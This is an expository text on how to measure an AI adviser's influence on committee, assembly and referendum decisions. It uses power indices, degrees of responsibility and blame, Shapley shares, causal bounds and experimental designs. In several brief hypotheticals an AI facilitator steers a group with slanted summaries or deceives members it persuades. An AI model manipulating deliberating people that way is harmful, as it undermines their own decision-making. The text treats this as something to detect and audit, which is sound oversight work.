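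The Shapley–Shubik index is also an average chance of being pivotal. If each shareholder votes yes with probability *p*, A is pivotal with probability *p* + *p*² − *p*³. Averaging this over all values of *p* from 0 to 1 gives 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 = 7/12, or 58 percent. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015) cites a 1977 result by Straffin that the Banzhaf index fits members who vote independently, while the Shapley–Shubik index fits members who share a common leaning. A common leaning may be the more realistic assumption when one AI advises everybody.

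Both indices are zero for an AI that only advises, because an adviser without a vote is never pivotal. This is true under every voting rule, even if all four shareholders do whatever the AI recommends. An AI would have a positive index only if it could cast votes, for example if members delegated their votes to it, as members of Germany's Pirate Party could delegate theirs to one another online.

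The model can also include persuasion. *Power indices of influence games and new centrality measures for social networks* (2013) applies the indices to networks in which a coalition wins if its influence spreads to enough people. Suppose a three-member committee decides by majority, and one member votes yes whenever the AI supports a proposal but otherwise decides for herself. If the AI and the members are each equally likely to favour or oppose the proposal, the AI's support is decisive a quarter of the time. With two such members, it is decisive half the time. These figures depend on who follows the AI, which an experiment would need to measure.

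### Influence and effect

Häggström, Kalai and Mossel (2004), in *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority*, distinguish two quantities that are equal when members vote independently:

Influence = Pr[the member is pivotal]

Effect = Pr[yes wins, given that the member votes yes] − Pr[yes wins, given that the member votes no].

A member's influence and effect can differ when votes depend on one another. If the members of a committee of three or more always vote alike, nobody is ever pivotal, so each member's influence is zero. But each member's vote perfectly predicts the result, so each has an effect of 1. An effect can also be negative, for example when a member antagonizes the rest of the committee into voting the other way.

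An observer who cannot vote but usually convinces the committee has a large effect on its decisions but zero influence under the definition. An AI adviser is in much the same position, so a researcher can adapt the definition by replacing "votes yes" with "argues for yes".

But as Häggström and his coauthors point out, someone who always sides with the expected winner can also have zero influence and a large effect, and we wouldn't ordinarily call that person influential. The ambiguity arises because the effect is a rescaled correlation:

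Effect = Cov(result, position) / [*p*(1 − *p*)],

where Cov is the covariance, the result and the position each count as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and *p* is the probability that the position is yes.

Suppose an AI advises 100 committees and argues for yes in 50 of them. Yes wins in 40 of those 50 committees and in 10 of the other 50, so the AI's measured effect is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The AI may have persuaded people, or it may have sided with whichever position was already ahead, like Dahl's chameleon senator.

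An aim-swapping test would distinguish these explanations, because a coin toss, rather than the members' leanings, would decide which side the AI argues for. The test's spread would then be the AI's causal effect. If the AI had only been joining the winning side, the effect would fall to about zero. If yes won in 35 of the 50 committees where the AI argued for yes and in 15 of the 50 where it argued for no, the effect would be 0.4, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.22 to 0.58. This would not show that exactly two thirds of the original 0.6 was persuasion, because the coin sometimes makes the AI argue against a majority it would otherwise have joined.

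Effects are not shares of a decision, since every member of a committee that always votes alike has an effect of 1. They can still help explain how a common adviser changes a group's accuracy. Häggström and colleagues prove that if each member chooses the better option with probability *p* above one half, and no member's effect exceeds *δ*, a simple majority chooses it with probability at least

1 − *δp*(1 − *p*) / (*p* − ½).

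With *p* = 0.6 and *δ* = 0.05, this is 88 percent. But if every member follows the same AI, which is right 60 percent of the time, each member's effect is 1 and the majority is right 60 percent of the time, however many members there are.

### Degree of responsibility

Power indices and effects describe many possible votes, whereas a complaint usually concerns one that has already happened. The simplest test for a single vote is whether the result would have been different if one person had acted differently. In an 11–0 vote, no voter passes this test, so nobody seems to have caused the result.

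Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this problem by allowing other changes first. They define a degree of responsibility as

1 / (*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the cause in question becomes decisive. In the 11–0 vote, five other people must switch before any one supporter becomes decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning voters is already decisive and has a degree of 1. The five losing voters have a degree of zero because their votes did not help cause the result.

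The same definition can apply to an AI. In the committee that voted 7–4, the proposal would still have passed 6–5 without the one vote the AI won over. If one other supporter had voted no, the AI would have been decisive, so *k* is 1 and the AI's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If the AI had won over three of the seven, the proposal would have failed 4–7 without it, so its degree would be 1.

In general, let *Y* be the number of yes votes, *M* the number needed and *w* the number of voters the AI won over. If the AI turned nobody against the proposal, *k* is *Y* − *w* − *M* + 1, or zero if that is negative. The last column of the table applies this formula to the 101-member assembly.

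| Votes the AI won over | 7–4 vote | 11–0 vote | 54–47 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

An AI can also turn members against a proposal. Suppose that in the 7–4 vote it won over three supporters but irritated two other members into voting no. Without the AI, the proposal would have passed 6–5, so the AI did not change the result. Its degree of responsibility can still be 1, because the definition lets an analyst remove the AI while keeping some votes as they were, and doesn't count keeping them as a change. If the two irritated members still vote no, the proposal fails 4–7 without the AI.

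It is odd to imagine an absent AI irritating people. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar problem in which two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 if the analyst may imagine that Billy throws and misses, and 1/2 if the analyst rules this out because Billy never misses. Ruling out the irritated votes would likewise reduce the AI's degree of responsibility to 1/2.

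### Blame

Calculating a degree of responsibility requires knowing all the facts, including how many votes the AI changed. The degree of blame is the average degree of responsibility over the situations that someone considered possible before acting. In Chockler and Halpern's example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows who. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

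Suppose an official who is about to use the AI considers three outcomes equally likely. The AI might change no votes, win over one person in a 7–4 vote, or win over three. The official's degree of blame for the proposal passing is then

(0 + 1/2 + 1) / 3 = 1/2.

The degree of blame depends on whose knowledge the analyst uses and from what time. If a company never considered that its AI might persuade anyone, its degree of blame is zero when judged by what it believed before the vote. But if an ordinary test would have shown a 60 percent chance that the AI would win over three people in such a vote, and a 40 percent chance that it would win over no one, the company's degree of blame is 0.6 when judged by what it should have known. The analyst could also use what the company believes after the vote. According to Chockler and Halpern, different legal theories have considered each of the three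 relevant.

Focusing on the official or the company also avoids having to decide what an AI believes. But even a high degree of blame doesn't show that someone acted wrongly, because the definition doesn't fully represent intentions and leaves out whether the available alternatives would have been worse.

### Problems with degrees of responsibility

Degrees of responsibility don't add up to 1. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1, for a total of 6. If the AI won over three of the seven supporters in the 7–4 vote, its degree is 1 and each supporter's is 1/2, for a total of 4.5. Calling the AI "100 percent responsible" would therefore be misleading if it led readers to conclude that the voters were not responsible at all.

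A degree of 1 can also describe both a single voter who decides a 1–0 vote and each winning voter in a 100–99 vote, although the voters in the larger group might reasonably feel less responsible. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge this and suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. The Johnston index, a power index that *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) describes, distinguishes the two cases by giving each winning coalition one unit of power and splitting it equally among the critical members. The voter in the 1–0 vote gets the whole unit, and each winning voter in the 100–99 vote gets a hundredth.

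Another difficulty is that the result depends on which alternatives the analyst allows. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes an election in which one voter controls eight votes, another controls three, and both support the winner. If each must cast all their votes for the same candidate, the voter with three cannot change the outcome and has a degree of responsibility of zero. If they may split their votes, the voter with eight could split 4–4, which would make the other voter decisive and gives that voter a degree of 1/2. The degree would be the same if that voter had one vote and the other had a thousand.

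An AI adviser's degree of responsibility also depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose the AI won over three people in an 11–0 vote. If the baseline is silence, the proposal would have passed 8–3 and the AI's degree is 1/4. If the baseline is arguing against the proposal, and this would have lost three more votes, the proposal would have failed 5–6 and the AI's degree is 1. Including the AI in the model also changes the voters' degrees. The degree of a supporter whom the AI did not persuade rises from 1/6 to 1/4, because switching off the AI removes three votes but counts as one change.

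Halpern admits that the definition is naive and considers alternatives. One is 1/2^*k*, which falls faster as more changes are needed. Another is the fraction of possible changes that would make someone decisive. In the election with divisible blocs, three of the larger voter's eight possible changes would make the smaller voter decisive, so the smaller voter's degree would be 3/8. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the original definition matches how people allocate responsibility, at least qualitatively. Halpern cites later research suggesting that people also consider how many ways an act could become decisive.

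A degree of 1/2 doesn't imply paying half the damages. Under joint and several liability, a common principle of American tort law, someone who suffers a loss can recover all of it from one of several people who caused it.

### Shapley shares between participants

The Shapley value is the natural choice when the shares must add up to a fixed total. It averages each participant's contribution over all the orders in which participants could be added, and the same method can divide an effect between framing and information. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses it to divide responsibility for a bad outcome. There, the value of a set of participants is the probability of the outcome if those participants act as they did and everyone else does their best to prevent it.

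In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If both had braked, the first would still have had a 0.2 chance of failing to stop and the second a 0.6 chance. They crash only if neither stops. The probability of a crash is therefore 1 if neither brakes, 0.6 if only the second brakes, 0.2 if only the first brakes and 0.12 if both do. Averaging over the two possible orders gives

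First car = [(0.6 − 0.12) + (1 − 0.2)] / 2 = 0.64

Second car = [(0.2 − 0.12) + (1 − 0.6)] / 2 = 0.24.

The first car gets a larger share because it had a better chance of stopping. The shares add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the risk that neither car could have avoided.

The same method can divide the 7–4 vote. If the AI persuaded three of the seven supporters, the proposal passes only if the AI and at least six supporters act as they did. In a random order of these eight participants, the AI is decisive when it comes seventh or eighth, so its share is 2/8, or 25 percent. Each supporter gets about 11 percent, and the four opponents get nothing. If the AI persuaded only one supporter, it is decisive only when it comes seventh and one of the six supporters it didn't persuade comes last. This has a probability of 1/8 × 6/7, so the AI's share is about 11 percent.

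The AI's share would still be 25 percent if it had won over all seven supporters, because the calculation treats the people the AI persuaded as participants who could still have refused. If the analyst instead counts their votes as the AI's own, the AI's share becomes 40 percent when it won over three people and 100 percent when it won over all seven. The better treatment might depend on how the AI persuaded them. Someone who accepted a good argument still made a decision, but it is less clear that someone the AI deceived did so in the same sense.

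Researchers can also divide credit among an AI's individual actions. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) does this to help AI systems learn which actions earned a reward. It compares each action with one from a baseline policy, which may choose at random, follow a fixed reference or be the AI's own policy. The paper uses the AI's own policy for training, but that baseline would be a poor choice for detecting steering. If an AI facilitator always opened with the same slanted summary, the baseline would include that summary too, so the summary would get no credit for its effect.

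### Responsibility between people and an AI

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that Shapley values can assign more blame to whoever contributes more to a task. They also argue that an AI should answer to a standard of what it ought to have known and done, and not only to its causal effect. Their measure of overall blameworthiness compares an action *a* with a reference action *a*′:

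Blameworthiness = max{0, Pr[bad outcome under *a*] − Pr[bad outcome under *a*′]}.

This is an ordinary effect relative to a baseline, except that it can't be negative and someone must first decide that the outcome is bad.

One way to assess individual errors is to check whether a human working alone would have made the same mistake. In a test of this method on chest X-rays, a weak AI model could refer uncertain cases to a stronger one, which stood in for a doctor. The combined system made 73 errors that the stronger model would have avoided and 85 that the stronger model would also have made. The weak model had referred only two of those 85 cases.

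Of the 158 errors, Qi and colleagues assign responsibility for the two in referred cases to the human, and for the other 156 to the AI and whoever designed the referral system, although fewer than half were avoidable. This makes sense as a rule that an AI should ask for help when it may be wrong, but it doesn't mean that the AI caused 156 errors. The method is also difficult to use for an assembly. The researchers could run both models on the same X-ray, but an assembly's first meeting would influence its second.

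A group can also make a decision for which no individual is responsible. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, call someone responsible for a result if, at some point, that person could have guaranteed the opposite result whatever anyone else did. In a secret majority vote among 11 people, no voter can guarantee either result, so there is a responsibility gap whichever side wins. By contrast, Chockler and Halpern's definition takes the other votes as given, so each winning voter in a 6–5 vote has a degree of responsibility of 1.

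Naumov and Tao prove that, if participants know what has happened so far, a yes-or-no procedure has no responsibility gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however it unfolds, at some point one person can guarantee either result. For example, if a dean can either decide a question or pass it to a three-member committee, the dean is responsible for the result in every case and the committee members never are. The theorem does not hold for three possible results, because someone may be able to prevent each result without being able to guarantee any.

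An assembly that decides by majority vote therefore has a gap even without an AI facilitator. If a mayor could have decided the matter but left it to the assembly, the mayor is responsible under this definition, whether or not the assembly used an AI. An AI that every member always obeyed would close the gap, because it could guarantee either result. That would hardly be an improvement, so a procedure without a gap isn't necessarily a good one.

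People also speak of a responsibility gap when whoever would normally be responsible is not a moral agent, as may be true of an AI. Assigning the AI a share of a decision doesn't solve this problem, because the city still has to decide whether the official who chose the AI, the person who wrote its instructions or the company that built it should answer for that share.

### Which measure to use

The table applies the measures to the 7–4 vote, assuming that the AI turned nobody against the proposal and that the group would otherwise have used no AI.

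| Question | Measure | AI won over one person | AI won over three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the result have been different without the AI? | Comparison with the baseline | No | Yes |
| How much voting power does the rule give the AI? | Banzhaf or Shapley–Shubik index | 0 | 0 |
| How close was the AI to being decisive? | Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1 |
| How can we divide the whole decision among the participants? | Shapley share | 11% | 25% |
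| Could the AI have guaranteed the opposite result? | Naumov and Tao's definition | No | No |

An organizer deciding whether to keep using an AI needs to know only the AI's average effect relative to whatever it would replace, not any of these shares.

Degrees of responsibility are more useful in a dispute about a particular vote, because they take the margin into account. They are most informative alongside the number of votes the AI changed, since an AI that won over two people in the 7–4 vote and one that won over all seven both have a degree of 1. Shapley shares are useful when several parties have agreed to split a fixed payment or penalty, because the shares add up to the total. The parties should agree beforehand on who counts as a participant and what the alternatives are, because either choice can change the AI's share more than a few extra votes would. Blame better measures whether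 a company should have foreseen the AI's influence.

The measures can also rank two AIs in opposite orders. Suppose one AI wins over one person in every committee it advises, and each committee votes 11–0. Another AI advises a hundred committees. It wins over three people in one of them, where the vote is 7–4, and has no influence in the rest. The first AI never changes a result, but its degree of responsibility is 1/6 for every decision. The second changes one result, but its average degree is only 0.01, because its degree is 1 for that decision and zero for the other 99.

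## Estimating influence on one decision that cannot be repeated

To divide credit for a 7–4 vote between the AI and the voters, an evaluator has to know how many of the seven supporters the AI won over. Nobody knows this in a real assembly or referendum, where the vote happens only once. The evaluator can still bound the probability that the AI changed the result, and can make the bounds much narrower if someone planned the evaluation before the meeting.

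### What experiments on similar groups imply

Suppose an assembly with an AI passed the tram proposal, and a large randomized trial found that 60 percent of such assemblies pass it with the AI and 50 percent without. The 10-point effect is an average. The losing side wants to know the probability of necessity, which is the chance that this assembly, having said yes with the AI, would have said no without it:

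PN = Pr[D(*b*) = no, given that D(*a*) = yes],

where *a* is the AI condition and *b* the baseline. Like the degree of responsibility, it depends on the baseline, but an evaluator can put limits on it without knowing which votes the AI changed.

As with the flip probability, the trial can only set limits on the probability of necessity. Imagine 100 assemblies like this one. With the AI, 60 pass the proposal. Only 50 would have passed it without the AI, so the AI must have turned at least 10 from no to yes. It can't have turned more than 50, because only 50 would have said no without it. The probability of necessity is therefore between 10/60 and 50/60, or 17 and 83 percent. In general, if *p*₁ is the passage rate with the AI and *p*₀ the rate without it,

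max(0, *p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀) / *p*₁.

Tian and Pearl (2000) derived these bounds in *Probabilities of Causation* and showed that tightening them requires stronger assumptions. The table shows why those assumptions are needed.

| How the 100 assemblies would vote | Lowest PN | Highest PN |
|---|---|---|
| Yes with or without the AI | 50 | 10 |
| Yes only with the AI | 10 | 50 |
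| Yes only without the AI | 0 | 40 |
| No with or without the AI | 40 | 0 |
| Probability of necessity | 17% | 83% |

Both columns give passage rates of 60 and 50 percent, so a trial that measures only those rates cannot distinguish the columns. A larger trial only measures the rates more precisely. With 385 assemblies per condition, the lower bound has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 27 percent. With a million per condition, the lower bound would be almost exactly 17 percent, and the upper bound would still be 83 percent.

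The gap closes if the AI never turns a yes into a no, an assumption known as monotonicity. The third row is then zero, which leaves only the left column, and the probability of necessity is exactly 17 percent. This is the lowest possible probability that the AI was needed for this result, even though the assumption sounds favourable to the AI's persuasive powers, so an AI's developer has a reason to assume monotonicity. Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019) point out in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* that the assumption is hard to justify, because it concerns pairs of outcomes that nobody can observe together. It could also fail, since a facilitator that wins over some assemblies could easily irritate others.

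The lower bound exceeds 50 percent only if the AI more than doubles the passage rate. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often used this doubling as a test of legal responsibility, although causation can be more probable than not even when the rate does not double. In Córdova and colleagues' hiring experiment, the AI raised the number of successful groups from 15 to 26 out of 46, which is less than double. These counts put the probability that a successful group needed the AI between 42 and 100 percent, before allowing for sampling error.

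### Using what is known about the group

A different kind of data can narrow the bounds. Suppose the researchers also polled every assembly in the trial before the AI's first contribution, and half leaned towards yes.

| Assembly's first poll | Passes with the AI | Passes without the AI | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaned yes | 90% | 85% | 6–17% |
| Leaned no | 30% | 15% | 50–100% |
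| Not known | 60% | 50% | 17–38% |

If the assembly leaned no at the start, there is at least a 50 percent chance that the AI was necessary, but if it leaned yes, the AI probably wasn't. Even if nobody polled this assembly, the upper bound on the probability that the AI was necessary falls from 83 to 38 percent, because three quarters of the assemblies that pass the proposal with the AI had leaned yes. Kuroki (2012) derives narrower bounds from this kind of background information in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*.

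Evidence from the meeting can also help, though less than one might expect. Suppose the AI's only effect is to raise a particular argument in a fifth of assemblies, regardless of how they would otherwise vote, and no assembly hears the argument without the AI. Assemblies that hear it always vote yes, and the rest vote yes half the time. The passage rates with and without the AI are again 60 and 50 percent. The probability of necessity is zero if the transcript doesn't contain the argument and 50 percent if it does, since half of the assemblies that heard it would have passed the proposal anyway.

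Dawid and colleagues prove that, with these passage rates, finding every expected step between cause and result can never raise the lower bound above 50 percent, and it usually rises much less. If the AI's influence passes through a long chain of similar steps and the evaluator confirms every one, the lower bound rises only from 17 to 28 percent. A missing step can rule out the AI as a cause, so a transcript is more useful for clearing an AI than for proving that it changed the result.

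### Parallel panels

A city can also convene a second assembly on the same question without the AI. But even with random assignment, the two panels can differ a great deal by chance. If the public is evenly divided, support in two panels of 101 will differ by about 14 points or more one time in 20, even if the city runs them the same way. Discussion makes the difference larger.

Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, describe three citizens' juries on wind farms in Scotland, with 47 jurors in total and the same facilitators and format. None used an AI. On a scale of support for wind power from −12 to 12, the juries' averages moved from 2.7 to 0.9, from 4.3 to 2.3, and from 0.4 to −8.2. If the last jury alone had used an AI, the AI would have looked extremely influential. But the researchers didn't randomly assign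 jurors to places, and the last jury met in Helensburgh, where a developer was planning a wind farm nearby. In one of the other towns, two of the five witnesses were also different. Drawing all the juries from one pool of people would remove the local differences but not the effects of particular jurors.

With one panel per condition, the evaluator can't tell how much panels vary without the AI. Three per condition are still too few for a permutation test, which compares the actual result with the results from every other way of assigning the panels. There are 20 ways to split six panels evenly, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four per condition, there are 70 ways, and the smallest p-value is 0.03.

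Matching people on their initial opinions before splitting them into panels makes the panels more alike, and larger panels are easier to balance. Li and colleagues instead used initial opinions to try to give each three-person group at least one supporter and one opponent. They managed this for most groups discussing facial recognition, but 53 percent of the groups discussing public broadcasting had no opposing views.

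The parallel panel should also have the same reason to take its vote seriously. The city could tell every panel that, after all of them have voted, it will pick one panel's vote at random to be binding.

### Randomizing inside the real process

When only one assembly will meet, the evaluator can randomize which of its members receive which brief. Suppose a random 50 of the 101 members receive the AI's brief and the other 51 receive the civil servants'. In a private vote before any discussion, 29 of the 50 favour the proposal (58 percent), compared with 25 of the 51 (49 percent). The difference amounts to four or five extra votes among the members who received the AI's brief, enough to have decided the 54–47 result. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of five votes to a gain of 14.

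A referendum has enough voters for a precise estimate. With 5,000 survey respondents in each condition, the confidence interval would extend only about 2 percentage points either way. In *Scaling up Deliberation*, Suiter, Muradova and colleagues report an experiment they ran before Ireland's 2018 referendum on blasphemy to test whether a statement like those written by citizens' panels can influence voters who were not on a panel. An evaluator could test an AI's summary the same way during a campaign. However, survey respondents may behave differently from people who come across the summary on their own.

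Once an assembly's members start talking, interference makes comparisons between individuals misleading. Randomizing whole tables reduces this problem. Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment by Esterling and colleagues that randomly assigned 2,793 people to tables of about eight in 19 American town halls, so the logistics are manageable. If the assembly has 20 proposals to decide, the evaluator could instead have the AI brief members on ten chosen at random. This would estimate the AI's average effect on that assembly's decisions, but not its effect on the tram proposal in particular.

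### Private votes before and after each contribution

Repeated private votes show when people changed their minds. The Scottish jurors completed questionnaires at the start, after hearing the witnesses, after a break of two or three weeks, and after deliberating. Average support for wind power fell by 3.1 points while they heard the witnesses, hardly at all during the break, and by 0.8 points during deliberation. Most of the drop came in the first period, but the jurors heard several witnesses and talked among themselves then, so the questionnaires don't show which witness mattered.

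Votes taken before and after the AI's contribution are more informative when they are close together. If members vote privately, read the AI's summary in silence and vote again five minutes later, little else can have changed their minds. Some people will still change their answer just because they had time to think. To account for this, the evaluator can have a random half read the summary only after the second vote. The difference in how much the two halves changed their votes estimates the summary's immediate effect, which later discussion may strengthen or undo.

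The evaluator needs to link each person's answers from before and after a summary, because the totals can stay the same even when people switch in both directions. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) measure this reshuffling in two online deliberative polls with 6,342 and 1,529 participants. They use Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of people whose opinions stay in the same order minus the share whose opinions swap order, leaving ties aside. It is 1 if everyone's opinion moves in parallel and falls as more pairs swap.

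Frequent voting may affect the outcome, for instance by making people reluctant to abandon a position they have just recorded. Three votes may be a reasonable compromise, with one before the AI's first contribution, one before its most important summary, and one after that summary.

### Tracing influence from records

If nobody randomized anything or took private votes, the evaluator has to work from documents and interviews. Political scientists who study lobbying have the same problem. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) describes three approaches, each of which has an equivalent for an AI.

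Process-tracing follows the steps from a lobbyist's actions to the decision. To apply it to an AI, the evaluator would look for an argument that first appears in the AI's summary, find members who repeated it, and check whether those members changed sides. Dür warns that gaps in the records can make influence look smaller than it was.

Another approach is to ask people who they think influenced the decision. This measures perceptions, and they may have reasons to exaggerate or deny influence. In European trade policy, for example, campaign groups complain that business has all the influence, while business lobbyists complain about the power of campaign groups. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) relied on participants' and facilitators' reports to test AI personas that spoke for absent stakeholders in a 19-person student assembly. People said that the tool started new discussions and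 raised perspectives they hadn't considered. These reports are useful feedback on the tool, but they don't show that the assembly would have decided differently without it.

Preference attainment compares the outcome with what the lobbyist wanted. It can detect influence that left no trace in the records, but it also counts as influential anyone who wanted what would have happened anyway, such as Dahl's chameleon senator. The result also depends on the fallback, which is what would have happened without a decision. Suppose an AI recommends $12 million for trams and the assembly grants $10 million. The outcome moved 80 percent of the way to the recommendation if the fallback was $2 million, but only a third of the way if it was $9 million. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) finds that assessments of lobbying success differ according to whether they take the fallback into account.

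Dür recommends combining the approaches, since process-tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it. This is sensible, but opposite biases won't necessarily cancel.

Researchers can now use language models to trace wording on a large scale. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) matched public comments on proposed American regulations to the final rules. Agencies took wording directly from 11 percent of the comments matched to provisions they had modified, and from 26 percent of those matched to provisions they had added. In a blind check of 70 cases, people confirmed 80 percent of the labels. An evaluator could search an assembly's recommendations for an AI's phrases in the same way, but shared wording doesn't prove influence. The AI may have picked up the phrase from a member, or the members may have already wanted the policy and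 borrowed only the words.

This kind of analysis can fail when records are poor. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), an audit of rulemaking at the US Environmental Protection Agency, selected the longest proposal and the longest final document in each file. This paired a 2013 proposal with a 2024 rule in one case, and a proposal with an older final rule in another. About a third of the relevant comments belonged to clusters of near-identical letters, so counting each as independent would be misleading. The same problem arises when several group members repeat one AI summary.

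### Replaying the discussion with simulated participants

An evaluator might also use a language model to simulate how the group would have voted without the AI, though recent tests of such simulations against real groups are discouraging. The evaluator gives the model each member's background and opening opinion, deletes the real AI's messages, and has the simulated members discuss the proposal and vote, repeating this a thousand times. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) makes the general case for such simulations as a cheap way to study persuasion and framing without live participants.

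In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) recreated a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They used each of six language models to build 498 agents from real respondents' records, including age, occupation and party. In the real first survey, 57 percent of those who took a side wanted to resume construction. The simulated figure ranged from 29 to 89 percent, depending on the model.

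During the real three-day session, support for resuming construction fell only from 59.3 to 59.2 percent. The simulated discussions moved it by up to 18 points, and all six models ended with a majority for halting construction. Their final figures for support were 10 to 29 points too low, even though the models answered correctly, when asked directly, that the real panel had recommended resuming construction. The simulated session was much simpler than the real one, which had expert presentations and moderators, so some of the error may come from this difference.

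In another test, *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) replayed the discussions of 100 human groups working on a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent started from one participant's answer. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51 percent of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85 and 96 percent of the simulated groups under the model's two settings. Across all 100 groups, the human figure is 24 percent if silent members are counted as keeping their last recorded answer and 57 percent if only people who posted are counted.

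These errors are larger than most of the effects an evaluator would look for. Four votes in a 101-member assembly are about 4 points, and the trial effect assumed above is 10 points. Even the 24-point effect in the hiring experiment is smaller than Shao's 34- and 44-point gaps in agreement.

An error shared by the runs with and without the AI would cancel in the difference between them, which is the best defence of simulation. A model that always makes people 20 points too hostile to reactors could still estimate the effect of a summary correctly. But the Korean test gives reasons to doubt that the errors would cancel. The agents ended up in similar places, within 9 points, even when they couldn't see one another's messages, which means that much of their movement wasn't a response to discussion. They were also less likely to accept an argument when it came from a fellow participant than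 when it had no source. Both are errors in simulating how people influence one another, which is what the evaluator wants to measure.

Telling the agents their respondent's real first answer brought the final results closer to the real panel's, but mostly because the agents then kept the position they had been given. An evaluator could therefore make an AI look influential or harmless by choosing whether to tell the agents that answer.

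Spangher and colleagues found that only 18 to 30 percent of the feedback models wrote on proposed regulations aligned with real people's comments. Giving the models personas did not remove the skew in whose views they shared.

A fair test would check whether the model predicts the difference between conditions in randomized experiments it has never seen. If its predictions typically missed by 3 points, it might help estimate a 10-point effect but not a 4-point one. None of these studies includes that test. For now, simulated discussions are better suited to suggesting arguments that the evaluator can look for in the real transcript.

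### Records to plan before the decision

Most of the stronger methods depend on records that somebody has to decide to keep before the AI says anything.

| Record | When to make it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Private votes, linked by an anonymous code | Before the AI's first contribution and around important ones | Narrower bounds, and a count of who changed sides |
| Random assignment of briefs, tables or proposals | Before members receive any material | An estimate of effects within the real process |
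| Every brief, prompt and setting, with the exact model version | Each time one changes | Matching the AI's words to the decision |
| Who received and opened each message, with times | During the process | Ruling out influence through messages nobody saw |
| Messages the AI considered but did not send | During the process | Comparing similar moments with and without a message |

Organizers are most likely to overlook the messages the AI considered but did not send. The AI in the hiring experiment wrote only when its score for a possible intervention exceeded 70. Moments that scored 69 and 71 are probably much alike, except that the AI wrote only in the second, so comparing many such pairs comes close to a randomized experiment. This comparison is possible only if the system saves the scores, including those for unsent messages.

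Interviews can't replace a missing first vote. Dür notes that people misremember past events and that what they learn later alters their memories. A member whom the AI persuaded may therefore sincerely report having always supported the tram. Records may also exist but be unavailable. The Korean committee released individual answers only from the first survey, so Jang and colleagues could compare later totals but not track how any person's answers changed. Before the meeting, organizers should therefore decide who will hold the codes that link members' votes, how to keep the ballot secret, and which data to publish.
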